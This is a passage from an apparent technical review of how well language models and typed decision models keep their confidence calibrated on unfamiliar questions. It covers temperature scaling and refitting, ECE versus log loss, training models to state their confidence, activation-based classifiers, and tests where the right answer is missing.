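Decision models show a similar gap. Rastogi's main small model had an ECE of 0.034 on training sources and 0.069 on held-out ones. He also trained versions in which each word can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. These had a lower ECE on the training sources (0.026 to 0.029) but generally a higher one on the held-out sources (0.074 to 0.110), where their accuracy was also much lower. A developer who chose a design by its calibration on familiar questions would therefore have picked one that did worse on unfamiliar questions. All these figures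 were measured after temperature scaling, so they don't show whether the temperature itself helped.

Rafe and Das measured that effect directly. They took the probabilities returned by three open models and compared them with the same models' probabilities at a temperature of 1. The table shows the ECE before and after applying each model's stored temperature.

| Model | Stored temperature | Workflow decisions, 2–5 options | Social-science tasks, 2–6 options | Customer requests, 150 options |
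|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 2.35 | 0.161 → 0.060 | 0.290 → 0.125 | 0.090 → 0.254 |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 2.30 | 0.092 → 0.087 | 0.295 → 0.138 | 0.051 → 0.377 |
| decider-2b | 1.30 | 0.139 → 0.094 | 0.272 → 0.232 | 0.035 → 0.035 |

The Kev temperatures were fitted on development questions with few options. If the top option's logit is 10 higher than every other option's, a temperature of 2.3 hardly changes its confidence when there are two options. With 150 options, it lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.34, because it raises the small probabilities of all 149 other options. The larger Kev model also had an ECE of 0.243 on Banking77, which has 77 options, even though it had trained on that dataset. A temperature can therefore fit poorly even on questions like those the model trained on, if they have many more options than the questions used to fit the temperature.

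Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, report a similar failure when a temperature fitted on synthetic questions is applied to real ones. They trained a small model to route court communications and fitted its temperatures on synthetic messages. On other synthetic messages, the temperature for choice questions cut the ECE from 0.188 to 0.033 and lowered average confidence from 86.5% to 69.8%, close to the accuracy of 67.8%. When they applied the same temperature to MASSIVE, a public dataset of short requests to a voice assistant, with four possible intents per request, the log loss rose from 0.123 to 0.232. The model was right on 95.6% of these requests, so a temperature suited to 68% accuracy probably made its confidence far too low.

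Teke found a smaller failure on questions much closer to the training data. He kept four customer-support questions out of his first model's training and later asked them a total of 2,311 times. The fitted temperatures raised the smooth ECE on these answers from 0.027 to 0.045, though they lowered it from 0.051 to 0.034 on 255 other support questions. Teke suggests that temperatures fitted on mildly overconfident answers correct too much at other confidence levels. He computed no interval for the increase, so it could partly be due to chance. The increase was larger for his released model, from 0.036 to 0.064, but that model was trained on the four questions, so its result isn't evidence about unfamiliar ones.

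Teke's check on a separate part of his validation data didn't prevent the failure, because that data contained none of the four held-out questions. Testing on additional familiar questions can show that a temperature was fitted to too few answers, but not that it will fail on a new task.

Geuter and colleagues made the widest comparison, fitting temperatures for 21 systems by other developers on questions like their own training data, again with a lower limit of 1. On OpenDecisions, the temperatures raised the combined accuracy and calibration score by up to 3.8 points for nine systems, left it unchanged for nine, and lowered it for three. The largest drop was for Jev, from 80.1 to 78.8.

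In another experiment, they fitted a single temperature to several versions of two models and measured the average ECE on six public datasets. The temperature raised the error for all four versions of the larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, from a range of 0.056–0.079 to 0.063–0.089. But it cut the error from 0.193 to 0.099 for one version of the smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B.

In these results, carried temperatures mostly help models that start out badly calibrated and often harm models that start out well calibrated, as expected if each new dataset needs a somewhat different temperature. The carried temperature removes a large error that the datasets share, but it adds error when there is little to remove. Even a mild temperature can add error. In Yan and Guo's results, a temperature of only 1.11 raised the ECE on medical questions, a subject the model had trained on.

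The average score can also rise while scores on particular kinds of question fall. With the first Jeff recipe, temperatures raised the overall combined score of the trained Gemma 4 31B, but lowered it from 77.9 to 77.0 on the 310 requests from real users and from 84.4 to 78.1 on the 35 questions in the smaller of the two calibration families. These groups are small, but real requests are closest to what the model would receive in use.

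### Fitting on held-out task families

Temperatures fitted on the training tasks tend to be too low for new ones, so developers should fit them on held-out task families. Two releases of a 4-billion-parameter model by Geuter and colleagues suggest that the difference is large. For the first release, they fitted temperatures on questions like the training data and got 0.86 for choice questions, 0.79 for yes/no questions and 0.76 for score questions. For the second, they used held-out families and all three values were above 1.1, so the correction flattened the model's probabilities instead of sharpening them. The training data and the length of training also changed between the releases, so the choice of calibration questions may explain only part of the difference.

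Several families of questions are more useful than many questions from one, because a developer can fit a separate temperature for each family and see how far the values differ. Suppose four families need temperatures of 1.2, 1.4, 1.9 and 3.0. Their geometric mean is about 1.8, and they typically differ from it by a factor of 1.5. The next family will probably differ by a similar factor, and a thousand more questions from the same four families wouldn't change this. If the factor is that large, the developer should tell users that the probabilities are approximate until they have their own labels.

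### Refusing to raise confidence

The rule that temperatures never go below 1 exists because values below 1 lowered scores on less familiar questions. When Geuter and colleagues applied those values, the combined score on OpenDecisions fell from 66.6 to 64.6 for the first release of their 4-billion-parameter model, and from 81.2 to 81.0 for the model based on Qwen3.6-27B. The models were underconfident on questions like their training data, but evidently not on the less familiar ones.

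This makes 1 a sensible lower limit for temperatures fitted on familiar questions. The limit does not prevent a temperature from lowering confidence too much, which presumably happened with Teke's support questions and the long option lists.

### Refitting on a small labelled sample

The most reliable remedy is to label some of the new questions and fit the temperature again. Rafe and Das did this for four social-science tasks, fitting each task's temperature on about 400 labelled questions. The pooled ECE of the decision models fell from 0.125–0.331 to 0.026–0.038, which is close to the noise floor for a test of this size. On the customer requests with 150 options, refitting cut the larger Kev model's error from 0.377 to 0.046. That is hardly better than the 0.051 it had without any temperature, so most of the benefit came from removing the stored one.

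Antunes and colleagues also trained a version of their model on real legal documents and calibrated it on others from the same platform. Its ECE was 0.011 on 9,092 further documents from different court cases. The labels came from another language model, so the ECE measures calibration against that model's answers. The result still shows that a temperature can work well when the calibration questions match the intended use.

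The number of labels required depends on how wrong the old temperature is. In the yes/no example, the refitted confidence has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy and n the number of independent questions. The old temperature has a fixed error d, the difference between its confidence and the true accuracy. On average, refitting gives the smaller squared error if

n > p(1 − p) / d².

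For a true accuracy of 65%, this gives the following minimum sample sizes.

| Error of the old temperature | Labelled questions needed for a better fit |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 11 |
| 10 points | 23 |
| 5 points | 91 |
| 3 points | 253 |
| 2 points | 569 |

The first two rows are too optimistic in practice. In about one in four samples of ten questions, the model gets half or fewer right, and then no finite temperature fits. A hundred questions of each type are a reasonable minimum for replacing a clearly wrong temperature.

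With few labels, it is safer to combine the old and new temperatures than to choose between them. Antunes and colleagues do this on a logarithmic scale, with less weight on the new value the more uncertain it is:

ln T = w · ln T_new + (1 − w) · ln T_old.

A standard weight for the new estimate is w = s² / (s² + σ²), where s is the typical difference in ln T between task families and σ is the standard error of ln T_new, which the bootstrap can estimate. Suppose T_old is 2.9 and the model is right on 65 of 100 new questions, which gives a T_new of 6.5 and a σ of 0.34. If temperatures typically differ between families by a factor of 1.5, s is about 0.4 and w is about 0.6. The combined temperature is then about 4.6, which gives a confidence of 70%. As another safeguard, when the new estimate is too uncertain, Antunes and colleagues use it only to lower the model's confidence.

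A different correction is possible without labelled questions if only the share of each answer has changed and the new share is known. For their "none of these" option, Antunes and colleagues shift the log-odds from the old rate r_old to the new rate r_new:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(r_new / (1 − r_new)) − ln(r_old / (1 − r_old)).

In Molas's example, where the share of spam falls from 50% to 10%, this turns a spam probability of 70% into the correct 21%. The shift acts like the offset in Platt scaling.

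### Predicting a temperature without labels

In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on many tasks with known answers to predict a suitable temperature from a language model's internal states. For a new task, the network takes only unlabelled questions. It predicts a value for each question, and the average becomes the temperature for the whole task. The researchers tested the method by leaving out one dataset at a time from collections such as MMLU. The predicted temperatures calibrated the models much better than no correction, and nearly as well as temperatures fitted with labels from the new task.

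This method can work only if the unfamiliarity affects the internal states. If tenancy agreements produce the same internal states as support tickets but the model is right less often about them, no predictor can detect the difference without labels. The subjects in MMLU are all multiple-choice exams, so the test covered new subjects more than new kinds of task. Training such a predictor requires many different tasks, because each task provides only one example of how internal states relate to the right temperature.

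In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token, using a predictor trained on ordinary instruction-following data. The training loss favours high confidence on tokens the model gets right and an even spread of probability on tokens it gets wrong. On three question sets that differ from the training data, the researchers reported calibration 10% to 50% better than earlier methods. Because the predictor can lower confidence on one question and leave it unchanged on another, it can also improve the ranking of answers, which a single temperature cannot do for yes/no questions.

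The extra flexibility also makes it easier to fit patterns that don't generalize, which may be why Lamb and colleagues found that per-token temperatures did worse than a single temperature. Both prediction methods require access to the model's internals, which rules them out for Jev. The results so far come mostly from models released before 2025, so a developer should treat a predicted temperature as a candidate to test on held-out families.

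A simpler predictor uses only features the software already has, especially the number of options. Laya has separate temperatures for different question types and option counts. Separate temperatures would also be an obvious way to avoid Kev's failure on long lists, provided the calibration questions include such lists.

### Low error through flat confidence

A high temperature can lower the ECE by pushing every confidence towards an even split. On unfamiliar questions with low accuracy, this can look like successful calibration. Suppose a model answers two kinds of yes/no questions. On a tenth of the questions, the logit gap is 6 and 95% of the answers are right. On the rest, the gap is 1 and half are right.

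| Temperature | Confidence on the reliable tenth | Confidence on the rest | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 3.5 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

Raising the temperature from 3.5 to 20 improves the ECE but worsens the log loss, which rises almost to 0.69, the value for a coin toss. The ECE falls because nine-tenths of the answers are no better than guesses, and the improvement on these outweighs the growing error on the reliable tenth. Software that accepts answers above 80% confidence could use that reliable tenth at a temperature of 3.5 but would accept nothing at 20.

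Developers should fit temperatures by log loss and never by ECE. They should also compare the log loss with ln K, the loss from splitting confidence evenly across K options, and report how widely the confidences are spread. The most practical measure of spread is the share of answers whose confidence is above the software's threshold. If the ECE falls and this share drops to almost zero, the correction has left the software few answers to use.

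Fitting by log loss prevents unnecessary flattening of the probabilities, but flat probabilities can still be the best result available. Rafe and Das found that the multilingual Laya model answered only 0.5% of the customer requests with 150 options correctly, about the same as guessing. Its ECE was 0.031 as released and 0.010 after refitting, lower than any other decision model in the comparison. On the workflow decisions, Laya's probabilities ranked yes and no questions worse than chance, and refitting reduced its ECE only by moving the probabilities towards an even split. The low errors mean that the probabilities accurately reflect how unreliable the model's answers are, and no temperature can make those answers more useful.

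### Deciding whether to ship the temperature

Deciding whether a fitted temperature holds on unfamiliar questions requires labelled questions from several task families that were not used to train the model or fit the temperature. A few hundred questions from each of five families are more informative than the same total number from one family.

1. Compute the log loss for each family and question type with the fitted temperature T, with the milder value √T, and with no temperature. The square root is halfway between 1 and T on a logarithmic scale, so it turns 2.9 into 1.7.
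2. Record the signed gap, the ECE and the share of answers above the software's threshold for each setting. Check whether the differences in log loss exceed chance.
3. Ship the fitted temperature if it gives the lowest log loss averaged equally over the families and doesn't clearly harm a family that resembles the intended use. A badly overconfident model, such as untrained Gemma 4 31B, will usually meet this condition.
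4. Ship the milder value if the full temperature helps some families but makes others clearly underconfident, and the milder one has a lower average log loss than no temperature.
5. Ship no temperature if neither value improves the log loss. If the harm is limited to a recognisable kind of question, such as those with long option lists, switch the temperature off or refit it for that kind alone.
6. If the fitted value is below 1, use 1 unless the calibration questions are a representative sample of the intended use.
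7. If the settings are too close to separate, let the costs decide. Choose the lower confidence if a wrong automatic decision costs more than an unnecessary check by a person.

Because these families have influenced a choice, the published calibration error should be measured on other families. The developer should also publish the temperature and the model's original logits or probabilities, so that a user with a hundred or more labelled questions can undo the correction and fit a new one.

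## How current models do on unfamiliar questions

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question. On new tasks, its predictions still partly separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but they were no longer well calibrated. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models on graded examples of their own answers, and the resulting confidence estimates carried over to new types of question.

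A higher ECE on new questions may come from too small a test or from harder questions rather than from unfamiliarity. It therefore helps to compare each ECE with its noise floor and to check how much of the drop in accuracy is matched by a drop in confidence.

### Stated confidence and the hard-easy effect

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to answer questions and state their confidence. They preregistered the study, publishing their planned analyses in advance. The models include Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, all from 2025 or earlier. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

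Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, where their accuracy averaged 59%. They were underconfident on science and SAT reading questions, where they did very well. The smallest Llama model was the one exception. Only 86 of the 230 logic puzzles remained after cleaning, so a single model's signed gap on them has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

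People show this pattern too, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect. These tests also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues wrote one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

American life tables give the exact chance of success. If q_i is the chance of dying at age i for someone who has reached that age, and a is the current age, then a guess of k with a margin of r years is right with probability

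Σ_{i=k−r}^{k+r} S_i · q_i, where S_i = Π_{j=a}^{i−1} (1 − q_j).

S_i is the chance of living to age i. If a person is 90 and has a 20% risk of dying in each of the next three years, the chances of dying at 90, 91 and 92 are 0.20, 0.16 and 0.128. A guess that the person will die at 91, give or take a year, therefore has a 0.488 chance of being right.

On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their average chance of being right was 9.6%. The comparison uses exact probabilities, so the noise floor can't explain this gap.

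The table shows results for six of the models. The last column is the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best achievable chance of success. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't fall at all.

| Model | Average confidence | Average chance of being right | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
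| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 54% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 54% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 53% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3 was about equally confident whether it had to be right within 1 year or within 20. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the six others. Several of the others are older or smaller, which could explain part of the difference. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 make a fairer comparison because they are built on the same base model. The slope was 0.78 for V3 and 0.05 for R1, the reasoning model.

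The simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect is statistical. Difficulty changes accuracy, but it changes confidence only to the extent that the model detects it. Any imperfect estimate of difficulty therefore produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. LifeEval makes difficulty unusually easy to detect because the margin appears in the question. A hard trivia question can look like an easy one, so the slopes on ordinary questions may well be steeper.

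*Beyond Confidence* (2026) finds a shift in the same direction with a different kind of self-assessment. It compares 12 models' accuracy with estimates of success based on several self-ratings, including one of effort. When the questions changed from a standard set to a hard one, the effort-based estimate rose relative to accuracy for all 12 models, by 13 points on average. Claude's estimate was 17 points below its accuracy on the standard set and 6 points below on the hard set, so a harder test can make an underconfident model look better calibrated.

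### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

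c − (q − c)².

For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Replacing the Brier score with log loss could make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. An answer with an even chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would receive 0.

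Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked evidence. On similar new questions, the model trained with their method had an ECE of 0.03, against 0.37 for the model trained with the ordinary reward. On six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, its average ECE was 0.21, against 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the untrained model.

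Confidence trained this way was much better than the alternatives but still far from calibrated. Average accuracy was only 6 points lower on the new datasets, too small a drop to directly explain the 18-point rise in calibration error. But the six datasets range from school arithmetic to very obscure facts, and these differences in difficulty could still account for much of the error. A model whose confidence stayed near 60% on all of them would be underconfident on the arithmetic and overconfident on the obscure facts. Average AUC fell only from 0.69 to 0.68.

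In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence twice. It first estimates from the question alone how likely it is to succeed. After reasoning and answering, it estimates how likely its answer is to be right. During training, the model answers each problem several times. If six of eight attempts are right, for example, the target for the first estimate is 0.75 on all eight. The target for the second estimate is 1 when that attempt's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong.

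*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why comparing a model's confidence with its expected accuracy on a problem differs from comparing it with the correctness of single answers. If a model solves a problem 75% of the time and reports 0.75, its error is zero on the first comparison, but its average squared error on the second is 0.19.

Finlay and colleagues trained two models on 30,000 mathematics problems and tested them on three other datasets. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, TriviaQA contains quiz questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. The table gives the ECE and AUC of the last confidence stated by the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters. The methods marked "lite" are simplified versions of other researchers' training schemes.

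| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.162 / 0.53 | 0.400 / 0.50 | 0.418 / 0.51 | 0.942 / 0.51 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.023 / 0.51 | 0.190 / 0.57 | 0.183 / 0.50 | 0.756 / 0.49 |
| Brier reward (Damani and colleagues) | 0.029 / 0.81 | 0.130 / 0.62 | 0.144 / 0.81 | 0.437 / 0.67 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.027 / 0.81 | 0.100 / 0.70 | 0.119 / 0.84 | 0.374 / 0.60 |
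| CALIBER | 0.022 / 0.80 | 0.025 / 0.73 | 0.111 / 0.86 | 0.399 / 0.67 |
| *Accuracy with CALIBER* | 82% | 58% | 57% | 5% |

CoCA-lite asks for confidence only before the model reasons. Its average confidence was about 80% on each of the three unfamiliar datasets, estimated by adding its error to its accuracy. On mathematics, its accuracy was 83% and its ECE was 0.023, so its average confidence was within about 2 points of its accuracy. Its AUC is also close to 0.5, so the model apparently learned to state roughly the same confidence every time. That confidence happened to be close to its accuracy on mathematics, where it looked almost as well calibrated as CALIBER, but was 76 points too high on SimpleQA.

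With CALIBER, the model lowered its confidence on unfamiliar questions, but not always by enough. Its accuracy fell by about 24 points on both GPQA and TriviaQA, but its ECE hardly rose on GPQA and reached 0.111 on TriviaQA. Difficulty can't explain the difference, since accuracy fell by about the same amount on both. GPQA questions, like mathematics problems, often require calculation or several steps of reasoning, while TriviaQA questions mostly depend on remembering a fact. The signs that a derivation is failing probably carry over from mathematics to GPQA better than they do to TriviaQA, where the model usually fails because it can't recall a fact.

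On SimpleQA, an accuracy of 5% and an ECE of 0.399 imply an average confidence of at most about 45%, down from roughly 82% on mathematics. This drop in confidence is large, but only about half the size of the drop in accuracy.

GPQA has only 198 questions, so the small errors measured on it are limited evidence of good calibration. Finlay and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question, but these tend to be right or wrong together. If correctness has a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, and the confidences fill five bins equally, the noise floor is about 0.05. A perfectly calibrated model could then have CALIBER's error of 0.025, or one well above it. The smaller model's 0.093 probably exceeds the floor. The errors on TriviaQA and SimpleQA clearly do, since those tests have 1,000 and 4,326 questions.

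Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, so that the early estimate learned from single answers and the later one from the average over attempts. On mathematics, the swap barely changed the smaller model's ECE, which was 0.028 before and 0.024 after. On SimpleQA, it raised the ECE from 0.296 to 0.529. A developer who compared the two versions only on familiar questions would have had no reason to choose the original. But each version appears to come from a single training run, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

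The model rewarded only for correct answers stated about 99% confidence on all four datasets. Reasoning models were the better calibrated group in LifeEval, but the commercial models in that study had been trained with much more than a reward for correct answers. The LifeEval task is also to make a forecast whose uncertainty the model can work out from familiar statistics. Longer reasoning helps with that calculation, but not if a model has learned to settle on an answer and then report near certainty in it.

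### Classifiers that read internal activations

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that reads Qwen3-14B's activations just after the model has finished reasoning and before it writes its answer. It is the simplest kind of activation classifier, which multiplies each activation by a fitted weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. They trained it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on three other sets of factual questions. The table compares it with the confidence that Qwen3-14B states in words.

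| Questions | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Stated confidence was still about 80% on EntityQuestions, even though accuracy there was 46 points lower than on TriviaQA. The classifier's confidence fell almost as much as accuracy did. Its error of 0.014 is within the noise floor of roughly 0.01 to 0.02 for 1,000 questions with ten closely related answers each.

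The errors on the other two sets exceed the floor. Difficulty alone doesn't explain them, since the model was more accurate on NQ-open than on EntityQuestions. NQ-open contains real web searches, and the reference list may omit correct answers to some of them, which would make any model look overconfident. On SimpleQA-Verified, the ECE of 0.075 is large relative to the model's accuracy. If it is all overconfidence, the average confidence is 14%, twice the accuracy.

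Damani and colleagues had much less success with such a classifier. Its ECE was 0.10 on questions like its training data and 0.38 on the six other datasets. Even when they trained a complete second language model to judge the first one's answers, the ECE rose from 0.07 on familiar questions to 0.24 on the other datasets. According to Xi and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues also found that classifiers on a frozen model's activations generalize poorly.

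The kind of question probably explains most of this disagreement. Xi and colleagues moved from one set of factual questions to another, and the model usually fails on both because it doesn't know the fact. Damani and colleagues trained their classifier on questions with missing paragraphs. Whether the text contains the evidence is a useful clue for those questions, but not for quiz questions without a text or for arithmetic problems.

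The choice of layer may matter as well. Damani and colleagues read the last layer of the network, whereas Xi and colleagues got their best results about 60% to 65% of the way through it, and performance on other datasets got worse in layers closer to the output. The underlying models differ too, so nobody can yet say how much each difference contributes.

On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems rather than factual questions, Xi and colleagues' classifier still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues reported the same result in 2022.

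The classifier mostly recognizes which questions the model can answer. Its AUC was above 0.9 on all TriviaQA answers together, but 0.65 when Xi and colleagues compared only different answers to the same question. Knowing whether a fact is familiar helps with any factual question. But in a long calculation, the model may know every fact it needs and still make a slip, and a classifier trained on trivia has not been trained to detect such slips.

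Most users of a hosted model can't read its activations, so Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the classifier's estimate. They took the original model's sampled answers, replaced the stated confidence in each with the classifier's value, and trained a base model from the same family on the edited answers. On the three unfamiliar sets, the average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and to 0.099 when they gave every answer to a question the same averaged value. The AUC rose from 0.715 to about 0.78. Correcting the original stated confidence by isotonic regression on TriviaQA left an ECE of 0.274 on these sets and could not improve the ranking.

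The model trained on the share of right answers among repeated attempts had an ECE of 0.227 on the unfamiliar sets, even though this share measures directly what the classifier only estimates and was the more accurate label on the training questions. Xi and colleagues suggest that the classifier's values reflect information already in the model's activations, so the model can learn a rule that applies to new questions. Some of the variation in the measured shares is not reflected in the activations, so the model can only memorize it.

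The method also worked for multiple-choice questions. After training on MMLU, the model had an ECE of 0.023 on MMLU and 0.057 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four. The AUC was about 0.85 on both. But the two benchmarks cover similar subjects, and the method doesn't detect consistent mistakes. When the original model gave the same wrong answer in every order of the options, all the confidence measures stayed between 0.65 and 0.89.

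### Typed decision models on new datasets

Jev's calibration varied widely across the six datasets that Messoudi and Mansar used for yes/no decisions. The table gives the ECE and AUC of Jev's probability that the answer is yes. The noise floor in the last column is about 1/√N for N questions, assuming the probabilities are spread evenly over the ten bins.

| Dataset | Is the text ... | Questions | AUC | ECE | Approximate floor |
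|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | a harmful request? | 850 | 0.963 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| ATBench | a record of unsafe actions by an AI agent? | 250 | 0.768 | 0.076 | 0.063 |
| StackOverflow | relevant to a programming question? | 1,000 | 0.790 | 0.099 | 0.032 |
| Aegis | a harmful request? | 579 | 0.936 | 0.183 | 0.042 |
| S-Labs | a prompt injection? | 1,050 | 0.947 | 0.185 | 0.031 |
| SciDocs | relevant to a scientific paper? | 1,000 | 0.917 | 0.290 | 0.032 |

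The errors on WildGuardMix and ATBench could be mostly chance. But Jev separates the two classes on WildGuardMix so well that its probabilities are probably near 0 or 1. That would put the floor closer to 0.02, so a small real error is likely there. The other four errors are three to nine times the floor.

This pattern comes from differences in what each dataset counts as relevant or harmful, not from harder questions. Jev separated relevant from irrelevant documents much better on SciDocs than on StackOverflow, yet its ECE was three times as high on SciDocs. The tasks in WildGuardMix and Aegis are almost the same, and Jev ranks well on both, but its calibration error is 0.034 on WildGuardMix and 0.183 on Aegis. A request can be harmful under one set of guidelines and acceptable under another, and "relevant" can mean on the same subject or worth citing. If Jev's standard differs from the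 dataset's, its probabilities will be too high or too low throughout, even if their order is right.

Results from two other general decision models support this reading. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, used through an interface for typed decisions, had its lowest ECE on WildGuardMix (0.103) and its highest on SciDocs (0.340). Upstage's Solar-Decide also had its lowest ECE on WildGuardMix (0.104) and its highest on SciDocs (0.357). Three separately developed models are unlikely to share this order by accident, so the datasets' labels are probably part of the cause.

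These results are compatible with the evaluation that found Jev well calibrated across 37 datasets, because that evaluation used choice questions. Options such as "billing" and "sales" make it clear what is being asked, whereas a yes/no question about harm or relevance depends on a threshold that the question may not state. A developer can reduce this ambiguity by writing the dataset's definition of harm or relevance into the question, but the effect on calibration needs testing.

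Training on the same sources didn't always fix the miscalibration either. Messoudi and Mansar trained the smallest Kev model on examples from all six datasets. The ECE fell from 0.225 to 0.024 on S-Labs and from 0.255 to 0.059 on ATBench, but it stayed at about 0.12 on WildGuardMix and SciDocs. The AUC rose on all six, so training on familiar data improved the ranking more reliably than the calibration.

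In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) tested their own typed decision models on 10,027 questions, grouped by distance from the training data. The SanSi models pass a question through the same network layers up to eight times before answering. Gan and colleagues trained the other models in the table on the same questions.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, unfamiliar sources | ECE, all questions | AUC for missing evidence |
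|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 76.1% | 52.3% | 0.069 | 0.77 |
| Ouro-1.4B, one pass | 77.3% | 51.3% | 0.137 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 70.1% | 0.113 | 0.95 |
| SanSi, eight passes | 86.6% | 68.0% | 0.093 | 0.94 |
| SanSi-2.6B, eight passes | 88.4% | 71.6% | 0.078 | 0.94 |

Accuracy fell by 17 to 26 points on unfamiliar sources. SanSi's accuracy on the whole test was 72%, so if it had kept the roughly 87% confidence that suited its familiar questions, its overall ECE would have been at least 0.14. Its measured ECE was 0.093, so its confidence probably fell along with its accuracy, but not by enough. All the calibration errors are well above the noise floor of about 0.01 for a test of this size.

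In the first two rows, SmolLM2 and the single-pass Ouro model have the same shape, the same training questions and almost the same accuracy, but Ouro's ECE is twice as high, so question difficulty doesn't explain the difference. The models otherwise differ only in how their developers pretrained them. More computation on a question didn't steadily improve calibration. Gan and colleagues found that confidence kept rising after the answers had stopped changing. SanSi's ECE was 0.082 after three passes and 0.093 after eight, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

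### When the right answer is missing

The last column of that table shows how well confidence separates questions with the necessary evidence from questions without it. SmolLM2 has the lowest ECE but separates them worst. Gan and colleagues trained all these models to divide their probability evenly when the text doesn't contain the evidence, so their training included this type of task. The better models' high values show that a typed decision model can learn to respond to missing information.

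Sharma and colleagues tested a more severe case by removing the correct team from the options for 54 support tickets. This made every answer wrong, however easy or hard the ticket was. They repeated the test with "none of the above" as an option.

| Model | Confidence, right team listed | Confidence, right team removed | AUC between the two | Chose "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 56% |
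| Laya, English version | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 100% |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 76% |
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 96% |
| Kev, 4 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 93% |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 98% |

Jev was 89% confident on average in answers that could not be right. It was also the most accurate of these models on most of the benchmark's other questions, so a user could not have foreseen this problem from high accuracy or good calibration on ordinary tickets. With only 54 tickets, the 56% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, but Jev is far behind the Kev models even at the top of that range.

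The Kev models are somewhat underconfident on ordinary tickets, and a generally cautious model would look better in this test even if its confidence didn't depend on whether the right team was listed. But caution can't fully explain the results, because lowering every confidence by the same rule would leave the AUC unchanged. The largest Kev model had an AUC of 0.99, which means its confidence was almost always lower when the right team was missing.

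Jev reacted the same way when Sharma and colleagues removed the customer's service tier, which left two priority levels equally plausible. In both tests, its probabilities seem to depend on which option fits best, and little on how well that option fits. Jev's training data is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it included questions without a right answer. Adding "none of the above" helps, but Jev still chose a wrong team for nearly half of these tickets. A developer who expects such cases should test them separately.
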